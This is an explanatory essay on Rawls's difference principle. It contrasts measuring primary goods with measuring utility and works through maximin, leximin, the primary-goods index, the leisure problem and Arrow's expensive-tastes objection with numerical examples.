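# Primary goods or utility: what Rawls's difference principle measures

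## One rule, two possible measures

The difference principle is a rule for judging how a society distributes income, wealth and the powers of office. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) published it in 1971 as part of his theory of justice as fairness. It allows some people to have more than others only if the arrangement works to the greatest benefit of those who have least. Company founders may therefore earn far more than cleaners, provided that no other workable arrangement would leave the cleaners better off. Even a perfectly equal economy violates the principle if some inequality would make the worst-off people better off.

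To apply the difference principle, one must first identify who has least, which depends on what one measures. Rawls measures *primary goods*, which are things citizens need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties, opportunities, powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Economists who restate the principle often measure *utility* instead, a number representing how satisfied a person is or how far their preferences are met. Different people can be worst off under the two measures, and applying the same principle can then favor opposite policies.

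### Where the principle stands in Rawls's theory

Rawls proposed two principles of justice, in a fixed order of priority. The first gives everyone an equal right to the same basic liberties, including the vote, free speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second has two parts. One is fair equality of opportunity, meaning that people with similar talents and a similar willingness to use them should have similar prospects whatever class they come from. The other, which ranks below it, is the difference principle.

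Under this order, a government cannot take away the vote and make up for it with higher wages. It also cannot bar a group from public office, even if the exclusion would make everyone richer, including the poorest. The difference principle therefore governs only the inequalities that remain once liberty and opportunity are secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* describes these as inequalities in income and wealth and in positions of power and responsibility.

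The principle also applies to institutions, such as property law, markets and taxation, and not to the distribution of particular things among particular people. Rawls therefore compares *representative positions*, or typical places in the social structure, rather than named individuals. In his example, he compares the prospects of someone born into the entrepreneurial class with those of someone born into the class of unskilled workers. The entrepreneur's better prospects are justified only if reducing them would make the worker's even worse, perhaps because large rewards speed up innovation and workers share in the gains. Rawls claimed that anyone who defends the inequality has to show something of this kind, but he did not claim that it happens.

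Rawls argues for both principles with a thought experiment, the *original position*, in which imagined parties choose principles for their society from a list of the main conceptions of justice. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology and economics but nothing about their own characteristics, their own values or their society's history. This prevents them from favouring their own class or religion.

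### Maximin and leximin

Whatever the difference principle measures, it follows a procedure called *maximin*, which selects the option whose lowest value is highest. Suppose one option gives three people 3, 5 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. Maximin selects the second because its lowest value is 4 rather than 3, even though the first has the larger total, 17 to 12.

Maximin ranks 3, 5 and 9 level with 3, 6 and 7, since both have a lowest value of 3. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest if those also tie, and so on. Here it picks the second option, because 6 is higher than 5. Maximin also counts a change from 3 and 5 to 3 and 9 as no improvement, even though it helps one person and hurts nobody. The economists Blackorby and Bossert (2004) note in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that maximin therefore violates the strong Pareto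 principle, while leximin satisfies it. Under this principle, one option is better than another if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Rawls set out a version of leximin for representative positions, but he kept to the simpler rule. He expected that where the better off stand to gain a great deal, there will nearly always be some way to make the worst off gain as well.

Neither definition specifies what the numbers measure, so calling a theory of justice "maximin" describes only part of it. The numbers could be dollars, years of schooling, or units of satisfaction. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture given at Stanford, Amartya Sen (1979) applies the same procedure to three measures. He defines leximin on utilities, describes Rawls's principle as maximin or leximin on an index of primary goods, and suggests near the end that one could also apply leximin to basic capabilities, meaning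 what people are actually able to do.

### Maximin as a way of placing bets

"Maximin" also has an older use that is easy to confuse with the first. In decision theory, it is a rule for one person who must act without knowing what the circumstances are. Rawls gives an example with three possible decisions and three possible states of the world. Depending on the state, the first decision yields −$700, $800 or $1,200, the second −$800, $700 or $1,400, and the third $500, $600 or $800. A person following maximin chooses the third, because its worst result is better than the worst result of either of the others.

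These numbers are the possible fortunes of a single chooser, and only one of them will come about. Under the difference principle, the numbers are the prospects of different groups living under the same institutions. All of them come about, so nobody is gambling on which one will.

Rawls thought the maximin rule for betting reasonable only in unusual conditions, where the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares little for anything above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and faces alternatives that might end in something intolerable. He held that the original position comes close to meeting all three conditions, and he used the rule there to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement is the one with the greatest sum (or average) of utility. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later denied that the rule could justify the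 difference principle on its own. A more moderate rival to the principle is a society that protects the basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees everyone a decent social minimum, and only then maximises average utility. People at the bottom of such a society could live with their position, so the risk of an intolerable outcome no longer gives the chooser a reason to play safe. Against this rival Rawls relied chiefly on reciprocity, since under the difference principle the better off never gain at the expense of the worse off. So one can think maximin a poor way to bet and still accept the difference principle.

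Rawls varied in whether he called the difference principle a maximin principle. In the revised edition of his 1971 book he avoids calling it a maximin criterion, partly because the name might suggest that the main argument for the principle rests on an extreme fear of risk. Shenoy and Martin, in a formal study of the principle, cite papers from 1974 and 1978 in which he describes it as a maximin principle.

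### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Utility can be ordinal or cardinal. *Ordinal* utility records only the order of someone's preferences. If Ann likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 100, 50 and 1. *Cardinal* utility also records the relative sizes of the gaps, so it can show that the step from water to coffee matters twice as much to Ann as the step from coffee to tea. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but if one rise in temperature is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit.

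Adding Ben to the example requires comparisons between people, which also come in two kinds. A *level comparison* is a judgement that Ben is worse off than Ann, without an estimate of how much. A *unit comparison* is a judgement about the size of gains and losses, for instance that Ben would gain more from a policy than Ann would lose. Maximin requires level comparisons, and adding up utilities requires unit comparisons.

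Blackorby and Bossert test what information a rule needs by changing the utility scale. If only levels can be compared, the numbers can be stretched or squeezed without harm, as long as their order is preserved and the same change applies to everyone. A rule that relies only on levels must give the same ranking afterwards. Suppose Ann and Ben have utilities of 8 and 5 under policy A, and 7 and 6 under policy B.

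| Scale | Policy A (Ann, Ben) | Policy B (Ann, Ben) | Maximin selects | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 8, 5 | 7, 6 | B | Tie (13 and 13) |
| Everyone's numbers squared | 64, 25 | 49, 36 | B | A (89 to 85) |
| Square root of everyone's numbers | 2.83, 2.24 | 2.65, 2.45 | B | B (5.10 to 5.06) |
| 10 added to Ben's numbers only | 8, 15 | 7, 16 | A | Tie (23 and 23) |

Squaring the numbers or taking their roots doesn't change who is better off than whom. Maximin selects B each time, while the sum gives a tie with the original numbers, A after squaring and B after taking roots. For any increasing function *f*, the lowest of *f*(*u*₁), …, *f*(*u*ₙ) is *f* applied to the lowest of *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, so the option with the higher minimum stays the same, but the option with the higher sum can change. In the last row, adding 10 to Ben's numbers alone preserves all gains and losses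 but not the comparison of levels between people. The sum still gives a tie, but maximin no longer selects B.

Rawls counted it as a merit of his principle that it requires little information. Once we know which position is lowest, we don't need to know how far below the others it is. Sen saw this as a drawback when the numbers are utilities. Because leximin uses only levels, it ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above both 10 and 1 and 4 and 1, regardless of how much the better-off person loses. That person gives up seven units in the first comparison and one in the second, while the other person gains one unit in both.

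### Judging by utility alone

Maximin on utilities and the sum of utilities are both forms of *welfarism*, which Sen defines as the view that one can judge how good a state of affairs is entirely from the utilities in it. Welfarists may disagree about how to use those utilities, but they all hold that two states are equally good if each person has the same utility in both, whatever else distinguishes the states.

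Blackorby and Bossert think this is a strength. They argue that if one state is better than another, it should be better for at least one person, since otherwise reformers may make changes that benefit nobody. They accept that, on a welfarist view, liberty and autonomy have value only through what they add to well-being. This is already far from Rawls, whose ranking of liberty above economic gain uses information that utilities do not contain. Sen objects to welfarism with a more everyday example. A woman who demands the same pay as the men beside her may be appealing to the fact that she does the same work, without claiming that she is less happy than they are.

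The example now also includes the goods that Ann and Ben have. Ann and Ben represent typical members of two social positions, and each figure for goods represents an index, a single number that combines the primary goods that a typical member of a position has.

| | Ann's goods | Ben's goods | Lowest goods | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 30 | 20 (Ann) | 8 | 5 | 5 (Ben) |
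| Policy B | 16 | 40 | 16 (Ann) | 7 | 6 | 6 (Ben) |

*Primary-goods maximin* applies the rule to the index. Ann is the worst off on this measure under both policies, with 20 under A and 16 under B, so the rule selects A. *Utility maximin* applies the rule to utility. Ben is the worst off on this measure under both policies, with 5 under A and 6 under B, so the rule selects B. There are no ties, so leximin gives the same two answers. The Pareto principle does not settle the choice either, since Ann does better under A and Ben does better under B.

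The two measures conflict because Ben gets less utility from 30 units of goods than Ann gets from 20, even though each of them has higher utility with more goods. The table does not show why Ben gets less. He may be in poor health, gloomy by temperament, or used to luxury. If he and Ann always got the same utility from the same goods, whoever had the fewest goods would also have the least utility, and the two measures would never conflict. Sen grants that if people were basically alike, an index of primary goods might serve quite well as a measure of advantage.

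Suppose that under a third policy, C, the utilities are the same as under A (8 for Ann and 5 for Ben), but Ann has only 10 units of goods and has learned to be content with them. A welfarist must rank C equal to A, while primary-goods maximin ranks C below both A and B.

Restating the difference principle as "maximise the lowest utility" therefore changes its verdicts as well as its wording. Sen mentions this restatement in passing when he lists the criteria that a welfarist might adopt. He describes judging a state by the utility level of its worst-off member as "a criterion often attributed to John Rawls", and adds in brackets, "Except by John Rawls!"

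## How Rawls's index of primary goods works

In the example of Ann and Ben, one figure stood for all the goods that a typical member of a social position has. Calculating such a figure requires deciding which goods count, whose holdings to compare, over what period, and how much of one good makes up for a shortage of another. Rawls made most of these decisions in two short sections of *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and changed some of them over the next thirty years.

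### The list, and the test for being on it

Rawls developed the idea of primary goods after the philosopher Allan Gibbard criticised a draft of the book in 1964–65. To meet Gibbard's objections to the veil of ignorance, Rawls thought he needed an account of what is good for people, and primary goods came out of that account. People behind the veil don't know their own aims, so they can't ask which principles would serve those aims best, but they can still choose sensibly if some things are useful for almost any aim.

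Under Rawls's original test, something is a primary good if a rational person would want it whatever else he or she wants, and would prefer more of it to less. Health and intelligence pass this test, as money does. Rawls classed health and intelligence as natural goods because institutions influence them but do not control them as directly as they control money. The index contains only *social* primary goods, which a society's main institutions define or distribute.

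In 1982 Rawls, in *Social unity and primary goods*, sorted these into five kinds.

| Primary good | What it covers | Shares under Rawls's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic liberties | Freedom of thought, conscience and association, the political liberties, the protections of the rule of law | Equal |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation | A real choice, against a background of diverse opportunities | Secured for all by fair equality of opportunity |
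| Powers of office | The powers and prerogatives of responsible positions, especially in the main political and economic institutions | May be unequal |
| Income and wealth | Means that people can exchange for a wide range of other things | May be unequal |
| Social bases of self-respect | Features of institutions that normally support people's sense of their own worth | May be unequal |

Every entry in the index is a fact about institutions or about someone's place in them. To find out whether a country guarantees liberty of conscience, one reads its laws and checks how officials enforce them, without measuring how free the citizens feel. The last entry is the social bases of self-respect, such as citizens having equal rights and publicly recognising one another as having them. Rawls excludes self-respect itself because it is an attitude. He later admitted that his 1971 book had blurred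 the distinction between self-respect and its social bases.

Rawls also understood income and wealth broadly. Members of a church have some control over its property, and professors over their university's funds. Citizens benefit from clean air and from public services that they don't pay for individually. The index can include all of these if necessary.

### Whose goods count

Rawls thought that no theory could weigh the claims of every occupational group in a society, such as dairy farmers, wheat farmers and farmers on large estates. He therefore gave each person, for most purposes, just two positions, that of an equal citizen and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. He did not consider other positions separately because people generally enter them by choice. For instance, he would allow free trade if it served equal citizens and the least advantaged, even if workers in an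 industry that depends on tariffs lost from it.

Many policies can be judged from the first position alone. Public order, safety regulations and national defence serve interests that everyone shares, and Rawls would rank institutions by how well they serve those interests, even if the rich have more to protect. The second position is needed to judge inequalities. Sex and race also become relevant positions if a society assigns basic rights by them. A legal advantage for men would then have to benefit women and be acceptable from their standpoint, and Rawls thought this would seldom if ever be the case.

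Rawls found it harder to say where the lowest position ends. Roughly, it contains people who have done badly in three respects: the family and class they were born into, their natural endowments, and their luck in life. He offered two practical definitions of the group, either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. If unskilled workers have 22,000 a year and the median is 40,000, someone with 21,000 belongs to the lowest group under the first definition but not the second. Rawls accepted that any such line is somewhat arbitrary and thought either would work.

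In the first edition, Rawls proposed to average over the whole group, so a reform can count as an improvement even if the poorest member loses, contrary to what the slogan "maximise the minimum" suggests. Suppose the group has three members with 10, 15 and 20 units. A reform that leaves them with 8, 18 and 22 counts as an improvement because it raises the average from 15 to 16. Rawls knew that this made his principle aggregative to a limited degree. He held that the parties in the original position should judge it in that form, and not as a protection for the single worst-off individual.

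The membership of the lowest group can also change with the institutions. Suppose farm labourers have 18 units and factory workers 25 under one economic system, while under another the farm labourers have 24 and the factory workers 20. The lowest group has 18 under the first system and 20 under the second, so the difference principle favours the second. The factory workers lose five units by the change, but "the least advantaged" refers to whoever is lowest under each system, not to a group fixed in advance.

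Rawls compares these groups by their *expectations*, the primary goods that someone in each group can look forward to over a complete life. A medical student living on loans may have less money this year than a cleaner, but her prospects are far better. In the 1982 essay Rawls defines the least advantaged as those who are born into the lowest group and stay in it all their lives. Their chance of leaving it does not count as one of their goods, because fair equality of opportunity already deals with mobility. A government therefore can't defend low wages by pointing out that a few of the people earning them will become rich.

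### Which goods need weights

With five kinds of goods, an index would seem to need a rate of exchange between each kind and every other, including a price in money for freedom of conscience. The priority of liberty and fair opportunity removes most of this work, since nobody has to weigh either of them against income. According to *A Theory of Justice*, this leaves only two things whose distribution varies, the powers of office and income and wealth. (Rawls had put self-respect aside there for simplicity. The 1982 essay adds its social bases to the goods that can vary.)

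Rawls then argued that the weights in the index matter only for the lowest group. The invented figures below show why, using the income and workplace powers of two groups under two ways of organising industry. Under the first, workers have some say in running their firms. Under the second, managers decide nearly everything and output is higher.

| | Workers' income | Workers' powers | Managers' income | Managers' powers |
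|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 20 | 2 | 60 | 8 |
| Managers' control | 24 | 1 | 70 | 9 |

Managers have more income and power than workers under either arrangement, so the workers are the least advantaged whatever the weights, and the managers' index isn't needed. But deciding which arrangement is better for the workers does require weights. If one unit of power is worth three units of income, the workers' index is 26 under shared control and 27 under managers' control. If it is worth five, the index is 30 under shared control and 29 under managers' control. The two arrangements are tied at a weight of four, and shared control is better for the workers at any higher weight.

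To find the weight, Rawls would ask which combination of goods it would be rational for the workers' representative to prefer. He conceded that the answer relies on intuitive estimates, which he said can't be avoided entirely. In the first edition he said that this approach narrows the appeal to intuition. People make a prudential judgement about what a person in the lowest position would be wise to choose, rather than a moral judgement about how authority and money compare in general.

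The argument works well where people who have more of one primary good also have more of the others. It works less well when comparing a badly paid local official with a comfortable pensioner who has no authority. The official has more authority and the pensioner has more money, so even deciding who is worse off requires weighting the two goods. Critics have pressed Rawls hard on where those weights could come from.

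### Income and wealth as a stand-in

Rawls usually avoided weighing primary goods against each other by looking only at income and wealth. He justified this in *A Theory of Justice* by assuming that people with more authority and responsibility are generally better off in other respects too. He called this assumption safe enough on the whole but offered no evidence for it.

Even if the assumption is true, it is not enough for what he needed. In the table, income and powers are perfectly matched between the groups, so income alone correctly identifies the workers as the worse-off group. But if we also compared institutions by income alone, we would choose managers' control, because 24 is more than 20, however much the workers' representative cared about having a say. A correlation between positions lets us use income to identify who is worst off. To use income to choose between institutions,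 we would also have to assume that the goods of the lowest position rise and fall together from one set of institutions to another.

In the 1982 essay, Rawls calls the version of the difference principle that uses only income and wealth its "simplest form". He says this form presumably can't settle the old dispute between a democracy with private ownership of firms and democratic socialism, since that dispute is partly about powers of office and self-respect. The essay contains no index for the general case.

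Rawls still used income and wealth as a stand-in for the index when he restated his theory in 2001. He identified the least advantaged as the income class with the lowest expectations, and he explained the difference principle with a graph of what two groups earn as pay scales change. Suppose both groups start with 10. Higher pay for the more advantaged attracts people into demanding jobs and raises output, which might bring the groups to 20 and 15, then to 30 and 18. If a further rise would bring them to 40 and 16, the difference principle requires stopping at 30 and 18, where the less advantaged group has the most. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, stresses that this argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Rawls did not want to measure gains from what people currently own, since past injustice has shaped those holdings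 and the bargaining power that comes with them. In the 2001 argument, income and wealth are therefore used to set the baseline as well as to identify who is worst off.

### From what people want to what citizens need

In the first edition, Rawls said that rational people want primary goods whatever else they want. Readers could take this as a generalisation about human psychology, which a survey could in principle refute, or as a claim that depends on a moral view of what persons are. Rawls came to regard this ambiguity as one of the book's two most serious weaknesses, and he settled it in favour of the moral reading.

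In Rawls's later account, citizens have two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. The other is the capacity to form, revise, and rationally pursue a conception of the good, which is roughly a person's idea of what makes a life worth living. Rawls assumes that citizens' highest interests lie in developing and using these powers, and his list of primary goods consists of what they need to do so.

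Rawls gives a reason for each primary good. The basic liberties let people develop and exercise both powers. Freedom of movement and occupation lets them act on a change of mind about how to live. Offices let them use their capacities for self-government. Income and wealth help them achieve a wide range of ends, and the social bases of self-respect let them pursue their ends with confidence. The two powers are also supposed to explain why liberty ranks above opportunity and opportunity above income, although Rawls said this needed a much fuller argument than he gave.

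A hermit who wants neither money nor office would be a counterexample if the list of primary goods recorded what every rational person wants. He is not one on Rawls's later account, because he is also a citizen who may come to reject his way of life and would then need the means to begin another. Rawls did not expect citizens to share final ends. He needed their conflicting ideals to be only similar enough that roughly the same liberties and all-purpose means would be useful to them. He derived the list from the idea of a citizen, not from an average of what the religions and philosophies in a society require, and hoped that people with different convictions could accept it.

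The change affects what the index measures. If primary goods matter because citizens need them, the index is not an estimate of satisfaction. If they mattered because people want them, it would be natural to treat a person's stock of goods as a rough estimate of how well his or her wants are met, and then to look for a better estimate. In 2001 Rawls said explicitly that a person's share of primary goods does not approximate his or her good as any particular religion or philosophy defines it. But the list now rests on a moral ideal of the person, so someone who rejects that ideal has one less reason to accept the list.

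### Leisure and the surfers of Malibu

The five kinds of primary goods do not include free time. The economist R. A. Musgrave objected to this omission in 1974, and *Leisure* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, illustrates his objection with two cases. In the first, a skilled worker earns as much in twenty hours a week as an unskilled worker earns in sixty, so they rank equally on an index of income. In the second, two people could earn the same, but one works while the other surfs all day off Malibu. The surfer ranks lower on the index, and the difference principle would then seem to favour him at the worker's expense.

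Rawls (1974) took up the leisure problem in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*. In *The priority of right and ideas of the good* (1988), he writes that the surfers must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. The 2001 restatement gives two ways of reaching this result. One is to assume that everyone works a standard day, and the other is to add leisure to the index. If the standard working day is eight hours, everyone who works it has sixteen hours of leisure, and someone who does no work has eight more. Rawls counts those eight extra hours as worth the whole index of a least advantaged person who works the standard day.

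Suppose the lowest-paid full-time workers earn 20,000 a year for forty hours a week. Forty extra hours of weekly leisure are then worth 20,000. Rawls fixes a value only for the person who does not work at all, but the table assumes that each hour is worth the same, so an hour of weekly leisure counts for 500 whether someone gains it or gives it up.

| Person | Hours a week | Income | Adjustment for leisure | Index |
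|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled worker, standard week | 40 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Surfer | 0 | 0 | +20,000 | 20,000 |
| Skilled worker, short week | 20 | 30,000 | +10,000 | 40,000 |
| Unskilled worker, long week | 60 | 30,000 | −10,000 | 20,000 |

The surfer now has the same index as the lowest-paid full-time worker, so having no money gives him no special claim. The two people who each earn 30,000 no longer have the same index. Everyone paid at the lowest hourly rate has the same index, however long they work, so people can't lower their index by choosing to work less.

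Rawls said this answer holds only if fruitful work is generally available. Without this condition, the index would credit 20,000 worth of leisure to a miner who can't find a job, just as it does to the surfer. The value he gives an hour of leisure is also open to question, because he picks the figure that puts the surfer level with the worker, whereas elsewhere he sets weights by asking what the least advantaged would rationally prefer.

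*Leisure* argues that both of Musgrave's worries are overstated even without the addition. The difference principle compares groups by their lifetime expectations, so one man's decision to surf need not affect it. He belongs to the lowest group if the cut-off is half the median income, but may not if the group is defined by coming from a disadvantaged position. Large differences in leisure might also already count through the social bases of self-respect. This is a fair answer to the surfer case but a much weaker one to the other worry, because skilled and unskilled workers are groups, and the difference in their hours could last a lifetime.

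Rawls was willing to extend the list further if necessary, even to people's developed talents and to states of consciousness such as physical pain. But he thought it much better to leave these out, because a public index needs information that is easy to obtain and understand. Leisure qualifies because hours are fairly easy to observe, and counting them doesn't require taking sides between religions or philosophies.

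### "Ordinal judgments of well-being"

Some readers took Rawls to be measuring utility, partly because of how he introduces the index in section 15 of *A Theory of Justice*. He begins by contrasting the difference principle with utilitarianism. Once we have found the least advantaged position, he writes, "only ordinal judgments of well-being are required from then on". He adds that the difference principle "asks less of our judgments of welfare".

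Economists commonly use "well-being" and "welfare" to mean utility, so a reader who stopped at this point would think Rawls was stating utility maximin. Rawls does not say until the next paragraph that the comparisons concern expectations of primary goods. Soon afterwards he defines a person's good as the satisfaction of rational desire, and says that utilitarians would not dispute this.

His method for setting weights encourages the same reading. If the workers' representative prefers an income of 24 with one unit of power to an income of 20 with two, the index that records this preference is technically an ordinal utility function. But it ranks only bundles of primary goods, so two people with the same bundle have the same index even if one is content and the other miserable. In the same section, Rawls refuses to consider the satisfaction that people get from using the goods.

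When Rawls revised the book, he removed some of the wording that suggested he was measuring utility. Representative people stood for "various levels of well-being" in the first edition, but in the revised text they stand for different expectations of the unequally distributed primary goods. He originally based the common measure on things everyone prefers to have more of, and in the revision he based it on things everyone normally needs to carry out their plans. He left the sentence about ordinal judgments of well-being unchanged.

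## Why Rawls refuses to measure satisfaction

In *Social unity and primary goods*, Rawls argues that satisfaction is the wrong thing to compare when citizens make claims on their society, even if economists could measure it accurately. In part of the essay, he responds to the economist Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, who had raised the problem of people with expensive tastes.

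### Claret and soy flour

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour, and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and old claret. Rawls's index ranks them as equally well off if they have the same income. Arrow also gave the example of a haemophiliac with large medical bills, but Rawls set special medical needs aside as a separate problem and replied only to the example about tastes.

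Utility maximin can require giving Arrow's claret drinker more income than his modest eater. Suppose each has an income of 20, which gives the modest eater a satisfaction of 9 and the claret drinker only 3. Moving 6 units of income to the claret drinker lowers the modest eater's satisfaction to 7 and raises the claret drinker's to 4. Utility maximin favours the transfer because the lowest satisfaction rises, even though the modest eater loses more than the claret drinker gains. It would favour further transfers until the two were equally satisfied or extra money no longer raised the claret drinker's satisfaction.

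Arrow described the extreme case of a person whose body or temperament lets him enjoy very little. He may be the worst off and so determine how everything is distributed, even though extra income hardly helps him. Arrow presented this as a consequence of Rawls's theory, but it follows only if the worst off are those with the least satisfaction.

Rawls does not dispute that income is a poor guide to satisfaction. He replies that this counts against his index only if it is unreasonable to hold the claret drinker responsible for his preferences. He thinks anyone who argues that it is unreasonable must suppose that preferences are cravings that simply happen to people. Rawls assumes that citizens can form and revise their idea of a good life, and he regards taking responsibility for their ends as part of that capacity.

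Rawls also argues from fairness. Citizens know in advance that, under the principles of justice, they will be responsible for their ends. People with inexpensive tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect. Rawls thinks it unfair to give these people less now to spare others the consequences of poor foresight or self-discipline.

Rawls states three assumptions on which this reply depends. Citizens must be able to adjust their preferences to the primary goods they can expect. There must be workable criteria for publicly comparing people's shares of these goods. And citizens must accept, at least implicitly, the ideal of the person that underlies the scheme, since otherwise they would be less willing to take responsibility for their ends.

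### What society owes and what is left to citizens

Rawls calls the resulting arrangement a *social division of responsibility*. Citizens collectively, through their institutions, secure the basic liberties and fair opportunity and give everyone a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations have to fit their aims to the means they can expect. A government that has given the claret drinker his fair share owes him nothing more if that share leaves him dissatisfied.

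Under this division, the strength of a desire gives nobody a claim on public resources. Rawls argues that wanting something strongly does not make it right for others to provide it, just as believing something strongly does not make it true. Religious toleration already works this way, since a state that protects a minority's worship does not first measure how intensely the majority objects.

Rawls allows that wants can matter in some settings. When we choose a birthday present, we think about what will please the person. A doctor asks what patients need to recover, and a teacher may consider how hard a student has tried. The relevant facts depend on the setting, and Rawls thinks that in questions of basic justice they are facts about what people need as citizens. Other people can dispute a claim about such a need by showing that a citizen does not require the thing, however much the claimant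 wants it.

Rawls had earlier used a different kind of taste against utilitarianism, the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others or in seeing them have less liberty. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that such pleasures have no claim to satisfaction, but points out that someone who wants to equalise welfare can exclude them and equalise the rest of people's welfare. Expensive tastes are harder to exclude on this ground, since liking claret, for example, is not offensive.

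### From *u*(*x*, *y*) to *f*(*x*, *p*)

Rawls expresses the difference between the two measures in a pair of formulas. He adapts the first from Arrow, and it represents comparisons of utility:

*w* = *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *w* is a person's overall well-being. The list *x* describes the person's circumstances, including property, rights, liberties and opportunities. The list *y* describes the person, including natural endowments, skills, powers of discrimination, final ends, desires, and anything else about the person that affects their well-being. Roughly speaking, people can transfer or exchange what is in *x*, such as a wine cellar, but not what is in *y*, such as a trained palate. The list *y* excludes only a person's sense of justice and moral feelings, because utilitarians define the right as what produces the most good and so cannot include a sense of right in their account of the good.

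The second formula represents Rawls's own comparisons:

*g* = *f*(*x*, *p*)

The number *g* is the index. The list *x* now contains only the person's primary goods. A constant, *p*, replaces *y* and lists the features of free and equal citizens who can cooperate with others over a complete life. Rawls assumes that every citizen has these features to at least the minimum degree required, so *p* is the same for everyone.

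Replacing *y* with *p* removes three kinds of information. The first is what people want out of life, such as whether they have a taste for soy flour or for claret. The second is how easily they are satisfied. If Ben gets little utility from his goods because he is gloomy, his gloom no longer affects the comparison. The third is how people differ in talent and bodily capacity above the minimum. Sen attacked this third omission, which needs separate treatment. Only the two moral powers remain, and under *p*, everyone is assumed to have them equally.

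Because *p* is constant, it cannot make one person's index differ from another's, so one could calculate *g* from *x* alone. Rawls includes *p* because the interests of free and equal citizens determine the form of *f*.

The two formulas lead to opposite conclusions about the transfer to the claret drinker. If income is the only primary good that varies, we can set each person's *g* equal to his income.

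| | Modest eater | Claret drinker | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* before the transfer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *g* after the transfer | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| *w* before the transfer | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| *w* after the transfer | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The transfer lowers the smallest share of primary goods and raises the lowest level of satisfaction. The two measures also differ when people's tastes change. If the claret drinker comes to enjoy beans, his satisfaction may rise from 3 to 9 while his share of primary goods stays at 20. A society that aims at high satisfaction can therefore pursue its goal by changing people as well as by giving them things.

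### A preference that everyone would have to share

*u* could serve as a public standard of justice only if all citizens ranked every combination of circumstances and personal features in the same order. If *u* gave Ann's whole situation a higher value than Ben's, everyone, including Ben, would have to think it better to be Ann, with her aims and character as well as her possessions. Rawls calls the preference that *u* would represent a *shared highest-order preference*.

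He takes the idea from the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who had a method for constructing such a preference. Suppose Ann prefers tea and Ben prefers coffee. Something about them, perhaps their palates, must explain the difference. Kolm adds this cause to the description of the options, so that people compare "drinking tea with Ann's palate" and "drinking coffee with Ben's palate". Once the options include everything that makes people's preferences differ, everyone must have the same preferences over them. Kolm acknowledged that this step is true by definition.

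Arrow proposed that people could make such comparisons by extending ordinary sympathy. Rawls grants that we do this to a limited extent. A rich person, for example, can easily judge that the next dollar would be better spent on someone poor. But *u* has to cover everything that might affect a life, including the ends by which people judge how well their lives are going.

Rawls imagines a society with two groups. One values gentleness, the contemplation of nature and the care of living things, while the other values self-discipline and enjoys the risks and rivalry of competitive adventure. Each group finds the other's way of life distasteful. Both ways of life are compatible with justice, but the groups share no standpoint from which to rank everyone's total situation. They can still agree on a constitution and on a fair distribution of income, and Rawls thinks this kind of agreement is what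 holds a free society together.

Rawls does not conclude that all ways of life are equally good. People may think some lives much worthier than others and advise their friends accordingly, but these judgements have no bearing on anyone's claim to liberties or income.

Rawls also objects to the kind of person that a shared highest-order preference presupposes. If Ben accepts the public ranking, he has a reason to abandon any loyalty or conviction whenever another character would score higher. Rawls calls people ready to do this "bare persons", because no particular commitments make their lives their own. Arrow, who did not endorse the view that Rawls built from his formula, had a similar misgiving and wrote that reducing someone to a list of qualities "is denying his individuality in a deep sense". Rawls thinks bare persons make psychological sense only if pleasure is the one ultimate good,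 since they could then compare any two lives by the balance of agreeable feeling.

Rawls's citizens also revise their ends, so the contrast is less sharp than it appears. The claret drinker must fit his plans to a fair income, which may mean buying only one good bottle a year. But he doesn't have to stop caring about wine just because a public scale ranks another kind of life above his.

The example of the two groups is convincing against a complete ranking of lives, but less so against rough comparisons. In his 1995 chapter *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, the philosopher Richard Arneson compares a sick, destitute and illiterate person with someone healthy, rich and well educated. If nobody can say that the first is likely to have the worse life, he asks, why should anyone redistribute money between them? Money is only a means, and a shortage of it matters because it keeps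 people from something worthwhile.

A Rawlsian can answer that destitute or illiterate people lack what they need to act as citizens and to form and pursue their own plans. We can establish this without ranking the plans. This is a good answer, but it makes the case for primary goods depend on Rawls's ideal of the citizen. Disagreement about the good life would not be enough to support that case, since people who disagree about the best life often agree about which lives are very bad.

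### A measure that citizens can check

Rawls treats comparing how well off people are as a moral and practical problem. Citizens who disagree about how to live need a common understanding of what counts as an advantage, so that they can make claims on one another and settle them. Economists usually ask instead how an outsider can know whether Ann is more satisfied than Ben. On that view, the solution is a better psychological measure of satisfaction, and an index of income and offices is a temporary substitute for it.

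Such a standard has to be public. Primary goods meet this requirement because citizens can in principle check them without examining anyone's state of mind. Rawls admits, however, that the information may be hard to get and that income is hard to measure.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not serve Rawls's purpose, because citizens would still disagree about whether satisfaction was what mattered. Someone who has taken up a hard religious vocation, for example, may expect little satisfaction and not regard that as a misfortune. Rawls therefore rejects the idea that an economist's theory might one day replace his index of primary goods, although he thinks economics is indispensable for working out the details of how a particular society should use the index.

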